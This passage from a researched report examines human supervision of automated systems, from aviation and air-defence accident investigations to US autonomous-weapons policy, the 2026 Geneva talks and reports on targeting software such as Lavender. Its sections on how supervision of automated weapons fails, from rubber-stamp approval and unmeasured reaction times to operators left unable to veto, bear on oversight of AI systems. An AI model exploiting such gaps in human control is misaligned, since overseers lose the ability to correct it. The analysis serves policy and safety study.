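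The operator also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots could not take over part of the flight and leave the rest to Autoland, so disconnecting it would have meant losing all of its help. That may have encouraged them to leave it on. A supervisor who can correct one heading without cancelling the whole task has an easier choice. One successful landing provides almost no evidence of how often the system would fail.

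### Why these records may not transfer to an AI pilot

Each system has a narrow task. Auto GCAS has to determine whether a jet is about to hit the ground, and investigators can check its answer afterwards from the recorded flight path. An AI pilot with wide discretion makes many decisions that have no agreed right answer. Experienced pilots might disagree, for example, about whether it should turn left, turn right or leave the fight.

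Auto GCAS also has a clear trigger. When it acts, the aircraft would nearly always crash otherwise, so even a clumsy recovery is an improvement. An AI pilot is in control all the time, including when the aircraft is safe, so a bad manoeuvre can create a new danger.

Pilots also find out when Auto GCAS has helped them. Someone who wakes up in a climbing F-16 knows that the system helped, and the squadron soon hears about it. An AI pilot that turns early to avoid an enemy leaves no comparable evidence, so its supervisor may never learn whether the turn was necessary. Auto GCAS also uses a manoeuvre that pilots already know, whereas an AI pilot may use unfamiliar ones.

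The existing systems differ most in how often they activate falsely. Engineers made false activations rare in Auto GCAS, and pilots gave this as the main reason for their trust. TCAS gives many needless orders, and crews often fail to carry out the important ones. The comparison cannot prove that false alarms cause these failures, because TCAS, unlike Auto GCAS, usually depends on a person to act. Still, the TCAS record gives developers reason to doubt that years of familiarity will make pilots follow an AI pilot's advice.

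Developers could reuse the method behind the nuisance budget for some of an AI pilot's decisions. In a simulator, supervisors could watch the AI pilot approach other aircraft and mark the moment they would normally intervene. Researchers could compare that moment with the last moment when intervening would still prevent a collision. If the gap were shorter than the time a supervisor needs to send an order, the aircraft would need its own automatic protection against collisions. The method would work less well for tactical decisions, because nobody can calculate the last moment when it would be safe to reverse them.

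## Accident investigations: too much trust, too little, and no time to decide

Service records can show how often crews obey a machine, but seldom why a particular crew did not. Accident investigators can sometimes find the reason in the recordings. Between 1988 and 2019, investigators examined two cases in which military crews fired on aircraft they had misidentified, and three in which airliners collided or their crews lost control. The people involved trusted their machines too much in some cases and too little in others, and in every case they had seconds or a few minutes to decide what to do.

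### USS Vincennes: correct data that the crew did not check

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which gathers radar and other data for the crew's displays, had tracked the airliner correctly since take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew reported. The times are GMT and the distances are in nautical miles.

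| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 miles away, leaving Bandar Abbas | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet and climbing, 34 miles away | Announced a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Sent more radio warnings; the captain held fire |
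| 06:53 | 12,000 feet, 14 miles | Reported that it was descending; the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles | Launched two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

The crew's first mistake was to link a military radio code to the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to a ship's signal, and the identification supervisor used a separate indicator to question the new contact. The indicator picked up replies only from a set distance, and he left it set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, so the reply he saw, a code that Iranian F-14s used, could have come from an aircraft on the ground. Aegis never linked that code to the airliner. But another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large shared screen, where the mistake looked like any other data.

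An officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The petty officer who relayed aircraft data over the voice circuit kept reporting, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The investigators also thought he might have misread the range as the altitude. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, and the large screen could not show altitude.

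The captain had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He spent most of that time on a gun battle with Iranian boats and a jammed gun. Reading the altitude from a console takes a second or two, so the crew had time for this key check. But under pressure they had divided up the work, and each person relied on the one before. Their error is closest to disuse, because the main system was right and they acted against it, although nobody consciously rejected its data. They also misused the separate indicator by treating the reply it showed as the airliner's.

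Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found no negligence. He concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship and ignoring its warnings. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He cited the distance at which it would pass his ship, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals from the aircraft, and precedent. The captain of the *Vincennes*, by contrast, was directing a gun battle while the aircraft flew straight towards his ship.

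### Patriot: crews trained to trust the system

In Iraq in 2003, US Army crews made the opposite mistake when they acted on a wrong classification by Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A person must approve each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, which puts the crew on the loop.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide.

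Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this precaution failed. Interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The standby order had in effect put a person back in the loop, but the command to prepare the launchers also served as approval to fire.

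American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, two of which were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared this with about 41,000 friendly flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. If each flight counts as one chance for this mistake, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights. Both rates are correct, and they differ so much because enemy missiles were so rare that even a tiny chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft made a large share of the shots wrong. Parasuraman and Riley had warned of the same problem with alarms for rare dangers.

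Two of the eleven shots were errors, so even a mediocre crew's veto could have been worth having. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, a crew that recognised half of the false targets would have done more good than harm as long as it stopped fewer than 11 per cent of the shots at real missiles. But stopping a good shot may have been the worse mistake, because a missile with a chemical warhead, which commanders feared, could have killed far more people than were aboard the two jets. In that case the threshold would have been lower than 11 per cent.

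But the Army had not prepared its crews to use a veto. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this did not reach operator training. He describes a culture of reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key positions. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training. Officers had also suffered the loss of practice that Bainbridge predicted. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that 12 years of training against ballistic missiles had weakened their skill at keeping track of all the aircraft around them.

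The operators' job was also hard to do well. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over each engagement. It also blamed the poor performance of the system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio, and weak links between Patriot and other radars, which could leave a battery "very much alone". An operator in an isolated battery can veto a shot but has little information on which to base the decision. Hawley adds that a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part directly in each step. Giving operators more control therefore suits slow decisions about possible aircraft better than fast ones about possible missiles, and the problem in both incidents was that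 Patriot had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Ten years after the shootdowns, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements.

### A friendly jet taken for a missile in 2024

The crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a similar error in the Red Sea in December 2024. They mistook two American F/A-18s for missiles launched by Houthi forces in Yemen and fired at both, shooting one down and narrowly missing the other. Both people in the downed jet ejected and survived.

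The Navy released its findings a year later. According to *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman* (Mishra, 2025), which relies on reporting by The War Zone, investigators blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group. They also cited a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which suggests that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. *Navy's Shocking Mistake* (Conservative Free Press), a partisan and second-hand account, adds that the ship's systems for recognising friendly aircraft were badly degraded and that the crew lacked practice using them in that state.

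If that is right, the case shares a problem with each of the two earlier ones. The identification equipment performed poorly, as it had around the Patriot batteries, and a false belief went unchecked in a tense control room, as on the *Vincennes*. The published accounts do not establish what each display showed, so it is unclear whether the crew trusted a wrong classification or overlooked a correct one.

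### Überlingen: two orders that contradicted each other

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. Each carried TCAS, which issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of the equipment that would have warned him of a conflict.

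At 21:34:49 GMT the controller told the Tu-154 crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so. At 21:34:56 TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tu-154 and a command to descend to the 757. The Tu-154's copilot pointed out that the command was to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The 757 crew followed their TCAS command and descended too. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people aboard.

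The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tu-154 crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS order. It also found that international rules, company procedures and the manufacturer's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory about which order a crew should follow. The crew therefore had to decide whether to trust a machine rather than a controller with authority over them, after they had already started to follow the controller's instructions.

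If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended, keeping them apart. The controller's instruction would probably have worked too if the 757 had stayed level, as he expected, because the Tu-154 would have passed below it. They collided because the 757 crew followed TCAS and the Tu-154 crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, so he could not see that his own instruction had become dangerous.

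Aviation authorities later gave TCAS precedence over air traffic controllers, so a crew no longer has to judge in half a minute which one is right. This rule works because TCAS does one narrow job and coordinates both aircraft. However, the European radar data show that crews do not always follow TCAS instructions.

### Air France 447: control handed back without warning

Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. At 02:10:05 GMT the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine power. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls.

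The aircraft was still flying normally, and would have continued to if the pilots had kept the nose and the engine power close to where they had been until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. At 02:10:51 a stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. A stalled wing no longer produces enough lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover, but the pilot flying mostly kept it raised. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the three pilots did not work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing all 228 people aboard.

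The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, concluded in 2012 that the crew had not recognised the stall and so had not tried to recover from it. When the autopilot returned control to them, at night and in turbulence, they had seconds to start flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, which they had not been trained to do.

The instruments made the diagnosis harder. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. A pilot who judged each movement by whether the warning sounded would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The bars that show pilots how to steer also disappeared and reappeared, sometimes indicating that the nose should go up.

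This is hard to call either misuse or disuse, because the autopilot had already disconnected and the crew could not rely on it too much or too little. The stall warning was correct when it first sounded, and trusting it then could have saved them, but a minute later its silence was misleading. The crew had more than four minutes, longer than the captain of the *Vincennes* had, but each wrong control movement made the problem harder and left less height in which to solve it.

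### Boeing 737 MAX: a reaction time that held only on paper

Boeing added an automatic trim function called MCAS to the 737 MAX. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time. If the pilots countered it with the trim switches, it could act again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who used less opposing trim. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described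 MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Indonesian investigators reported in 2019 that the design, certification, maintenance and crew's handling had all contributed.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and about 35 seconds after the first MCAS movement the crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was so far out of trim and flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off.

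The NTSB had already compared Boeing's assumption of an immediate response with what real crews did. In 2020, a US House committee reported specific response times. Federal guidance allowed a pilot four seconds to respond to this kind of fault. In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The Ethiopian crew, who were also interpreting the stall warning and other alerts, took nearly nine times as long as the guidance allowed.

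A supervisor's override is useful only if it comes early enough to work. If the Ethiopian pilots had switched off the trim in the first seconds, they would have had a manageable aircraft, but when they did so half a minute later, they could no longer trim it. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to correct a fault, but nobody had measured how long ordinary pilots needed to recognise it.

### Why changing people's trust would not have prevented all five

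What went wrong varied widely between the cases. The times in the table start from different points because the decisions differed.

| Case | Mechanism | Was the machine right? | Time available or taken | Would more trust in it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Disuse: the crew overlooked correct data | Yes, the main system | 3 min 40 s to decide | Yes |
| Patriot | Misuse: crews acted on a wrong classification | No | About 1 min, for the Tornado | No |
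| Überlingen | Conflicting advice from a machine and a person | Yes | 36 s from order to collision | Yes |
| Air France 447 | Sudden return of control | Only in part | 4 min 23 s to impact | Only in the first stall warning |
| 737 MAX | Unrealistic assumed reaction time | No | 4 s assumed, about 35 s taken | No |

Neither teaching every crew to trust the machine nor teaching every crew to doubt it would have prevented all of these accidents. Crews taught to obey the machine unless they could prove it wrong would have avoided the Überlingen collision and perhaps the *Vincennes* shootdown. But the Patriot crews already behaved that way, and on a 737 MAX it would have been fatal. Teaching crews to doubt the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the Tu-154 crew another reason to ignore TCAS. It would not have helped the Lion Air pilots, who already resisted what the aircraft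 was doing but did not know which switches to use.

Extra time would also have helped in some accidents more than in others. Another ten seconds might have let the Überlingen crews sort out the conflicting orders. The *Vincennes* crew already had enough time to read the altitude, but nobody with the authority to stop the attack looked at it.

A second, independent source of information has a better record than general trust or distrust of machines, though it would not have solved every problem. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, so that one faulty reading could no longer activate it. Better links to other radars might have given the Patriot crews grounds to doubt a track. Fogarty recommended that Aegis show altitude on the large screen, where the officers making the decision would have seen a correct reading. But at Überlingen the second source caused the problem, because the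 crew received conflicting instructions, had no time to test either, and needed a rule for choosing between them. On Air France 447, the pilots needed practice in a simple action that would keep the aircraft safe while they worked out the fault.

These remedies can conflict if one system does several jobs. The supervisor of an uncrewed wingman might have to follow its collision-avoidance commands at once, check its target classifications against another sensor, and take over navigation if its satellite link failed. A single instruction to "trust the system" would be right for collision avoidance but dangerous for target classification.

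### Hindsight and the flights that nobody investigated

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the correct clue look more obvious than it was. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director, saying he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His own account deserves some of the same caution. In 1992 he had argued against using the automatic mode, and he describes the shootdowns as "incidents waiting to happen". He gave that warning before the shootdowns, so it is more than hindsight, but a person whose warning came true has reason to see the accident as inevitable.

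Memory is also unreliable. Several people on the *Vincennes* recalled the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when they fired. The recordings show it at that height only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several witnesses agreeing that the aircraft descended before the missiles were fired, which it did not. The tapes show what the consoles had received, but not why the petty officer reported the opposite, so "scenario fulfillment" remains a plausible guess.

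Investigators can also agree on the sequence of events and still disagree about the cause. Ethiopia's final report on Flight 302, published in 2022, concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the report included too little about the crew, which it believed could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures. Each body came from a country with a company involved in the accident, Ethiopian Airlines for Ethiopia and Boeing for the United States. Flight recorder data also cannot be used to determine how much a designer should expect of a pilot.

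The missing count of uneventful flights is a bigger problem for measuring trust. Crowe defended the *Vincennes* officers by saying that a captain in battle cannot double-check every report and must rely on his team. If crews relied on unchecked reports in 1,000 tense encounters and it went wrong once, an investigator would see only the failure. The habit might have saved several ships in the other 999 by leaving officers free to deal with real threats. To judge the habit, someone would also have to examine the encounters that ended well.

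For some of these cases, there are partial records of similar events that did not end in a crash. In January 2001 a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's order to descend although TCAS had ordered them to climb, and they narrowly missed another airliner without any deaths. The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar Airbus jets had lost reliable airspeed at cruising height, and none of them crashed. So most crews who met the Air France fault coped with it, which is hard to guess from the accident report alone. The sensor that led to the crash of Lion Air 610 had misled a different crew on the aircraft's previous flight, but they switched off the trim and landed. These records include only incidents that somebody reported or recorded, so an unknown number of others are missing.

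The lessons of an inquiry into one kind of failure can push people towards the opposite kind. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire back. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the *Stark* attack among the influences on the captain of the *Vincennes* 14 months later.

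## Human control of weapons: the rules and the reported practice

After the attack on the *Stark*, the US Navy changed its rules on when a captain may fire. Governments also write rules on what a weapon may decide by itself. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It allows American forces, with the right approvals, to field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike.

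### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a single target or specific group that an operator has selected, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft. "Any aircraft of this model" is too broad to count as a specific group. The software may still find and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This class includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which keep a person on the loop.

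Developers must design both classes to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this wording from the 2012 version, and it is central to the American position at the United Nations, according to an annotated copy of the directive from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The Arms Control Association points out that neither version defines an appropriate level. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

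An anti-missile gun and a planned strike on a house call for different amounts of judgement, which is a reason to leave the phrase open. But an operator can't tell from it whether 20 seconds per target is enough. The phrase also allows the judgement to come long before the strike. A commander who decides to send an autonomous weapon into an area has exercised judgement over the use of force, even if nobody ever sees the targets.

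Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgement, that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

| Weapon | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator marks one vehicle and a drone steers itself into it | Semi-autonomous | No |
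| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| An uncrewed jet searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same jet also has a mode in which a pilot picks each target | Both | Yes |

The ship's gun is exempt from the senior review because the directive makes an exception for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The weapons must be meant to attack equipment, not people. A similar exception covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The automatic mode in which a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet seems to qualify, because the exception depends on what a weapon is meant to attack, even if it hits something else by mistake. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases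 of urgent military need.

The directive requires developers to test every weapon it covers. They must test it in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must test any further changes to confirm they have not weakened critical safety features. A weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. If engineers adjusted an armed aircraft's targeting software overnight, as the X-62A team did with its flying software, they would have to test it again but might not need new approval.

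The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, but it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that people can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies a time limit for each weapon. A weapon meets that definition only if its operators can notice a mistake and react within that limit. Boeing assumed a reaction time for 737 MAX pilots without measuring it, and the directive does not explicitly require the Pentagon to measure how quickly weapon operators react.

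The directive also allows for some attacks going wrong. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the definition rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. The break-even condition involves the same trade-off, with a mistaken attack counting w times as much as a needless refusal. The directive leaves the choice of w to the people who approve and use the weapon.

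These duties bind only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that they do not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### What changed in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in September, apparently without a published revision. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

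That doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

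A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Outsiders cannot check this. The official describes more human control than the directive requires, so the department could change its practice without violating the directive. If Patriot still has its automatic mode, the statement is true only if that software doesn't count as AI or shots fired in that mode don't count as critical decisions.

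The AI company Anthropic asked for something close to what the official described. The Pentagon uses Anthropic's tools on classified networks, including for operations in Iran. According to the Bloomberg report, the two came into dispute because Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A department that always keeps a person in the loop could in principle accept that condition with little change to its practice. But accepting it would give a supplier a say in future policy, and the new doctrine allows for weapons that would violate the condition.

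The June memorandum, which names no company, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The government reasonably worries that a company could withdraw a wingman's software while a pilot is relying on it during a mission. But a developer may know about faults that the government has not yet seen, and these contract terms would prevent it from shutting the system down without approval.

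The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what it does and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition.

The Pentagon is preparing for many more such weapons. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day the Army issued guidance to speed up work on several uncrewed systems, including "autonomous fires", so that units have them by fiscal year 2028.

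### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what the rest want.

According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus in September 2026. The report sets out elements a future agreement could contain but does not settle whether that agreement would be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urged governments to turn those elements into a binding protocol within a year.

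The convention's 128 member states held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November and reached a compromise early on the 21st. They gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

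More than 100 states favoured a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia obstructed the talks and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the Guardian. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) lists Israel as a third main opponent. Ukraine, although at war with Russia, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

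Directive 3000.09 shows why the others want a treaty. One government wrote it, can waive parts of it and has now ordered officials to rewrite it in 90 days. A binding protocol would be harder to change, but the states whose weapons most worry the campaigners can refuse to join. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for taking the issue to another forum. A forum without a consensus rule could agree on a stricter text sooner, but Russia and the United States might stay out of it.

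The ICRC wants a binding agreement to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Depending on how negotiators define "unpredictable", the ban could rule out much machine-learning software, because testers cannot foresee everything such software will do in a new situation.

Such a treaty might still not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve, which is one of the most disputed uses of AI in war. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor data, without human input. A weapon falls outside that definition if a person approves the software's proposed target, even if they barely reviewed it.

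### Reports from Gaza, Iran and the use of drones

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and the officers said the check mainly meant confirming that the person was a man. According to the report, they knew that about one in ten of the system's markings was wrong.

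The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said its software was a tool for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore accept that software helped analysts handle intelligence about possible targets, but disagree about how much the analysts contributed. Prompt Media classes Lavender and another Israeli system, The Gospel, as decision aids that should not automatically be treated as autonomous weapons.

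The officers' accounts are hard to check because they spoke anonymously, and the army's official reply comes from a party with an obvious interest in the matter. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and what they opened on their screens, could resolve much of the dispute. The 20 seconds could be less alarming if, as the army maintains, another analyst had already examined the evidence. If nobody had, those seconds were the only human check on whether the machine had identified the right person.

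Less is public about the American use of AI in Iran. Bloomberg reports that the military also used Anthropic's tools in operations there. Separately, the Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The school is beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Bloomberg does not report that AI selected the school, so this evidence does not justify counting the strike as a failure of automated targeting. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help prevent errors, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

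Some drones can complete an attack after losing contact with their operator. Armies have a strong reason to want them, because an ordinary remotely flown drone becomes useless when jamming cuts its signal. The operator picks a target on the video picture, and software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target and the software only guides the weapon to it.

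But that person may be unable to call off the attack. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover its last kilometre, and a bus could pull up beside the target in that time. Homing missiles have long had the same weakness. A drone may also lose sight of its target and lock on to something similar, in which case the software has in effect selected a new target that no operator approved.

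ABC Color reports that the ICRC, which works in nearly all armed conflicts, directly observes a growing use of autonomous weapons in combat. Amnesty International, quoted by Human Rights Watch, refers to growing reports that armies are testing and deploying them. Neither account identifies a specific attack in which a machine chose the target, and an observer on the ground could rarely tell whether a machine or an operator had chosen it.

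### What a person's approval is worth

A person who approves an attack controls it only if they would have refused a bad one. Whether they spend enough time on the decision depends on what they must check. An officer on the *Vincennes* could have read the airliner's altitude in a second or two, and doing so might have been enough to stop the attack. Twenty seconds is too short to review why software has linked someone to an armed group if the link is based on months of phone records and contacts.

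A quick check can also test the wrong thing. Suppose software marks 1,000 people as targets, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. An officer who checks only that each person is male will stop five of the mistaken attacks and approve the other 95. Checking all 1,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours.

The refusal rate gives a better idea of whether approval means anything. With e (the machine's error rate), d (the share of errors caught) and f (the share of good proposals rejected) from the break-even condition, the refusal rate R is

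R = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

The share of a machine's errors that officers catch can be no higher than their refusal rate divided by the machine's error rate. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and officers refuse 2 per cent of its proposals, they catch at most a fifth of its errors, even if every refusal is justified. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, the same refusal rate would mean that nearly all the refusals were mistakes. The refusal rate is therefore useful only alongside the machine's error rate, and militaries do not usually publish either.

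An army could measure d directly by adding known false targets to the queue during exercises and counting how many its officers reject. The experiments on lethal advice give some reason to expect a poor result, although none tested trained targeting staff doing their usual work.

Weak approval does not justify removing the person, because an officer who stops five of every 100 wrong attacks saves lives with a few hours of work. But approval can do harm if commanders accept a less accurate machine because they believe a person is checking it. In the example, a commander who would never let software with a 10 per cent error rate attack by itself might allow it with an approver, although 9.5 per cent of its attacks would still hit the wrong people.

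An approver also needs to be able to refuse without added burden. Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, reported in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, concerns approvals of equipment, not of individual shots. Anyone who rejects a request to use such equipment must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. These steps may well speed up useful defences, but if a targeting cell worked the same way, an officer with a long queue would find it much easier to approve than to refuse.

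Responsibility for mistakes is clearer in the rules than in practice. According to Prompt Media, the UN holds that states and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The American doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the laws of war, whatever automated tool they use. But the person closest to the decision may have had no way to make a better one, or may only have followed their training, as the Patriot crews did. If an officer has 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence, it makes more sense to hold responsible the commanders who set that pace and accepted the machine's error rate.

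### Limits set before the attack

People who favour delegation reply that requiring approval for each shot would sometimes leave a base undefended. If 20 drones attack within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only 12 shots and the other eight drones get through. Hegseth's memorandum applies a similar argument to equipment, telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The directive's exception for defence against fast or massed attacks rests on the same reasoning.

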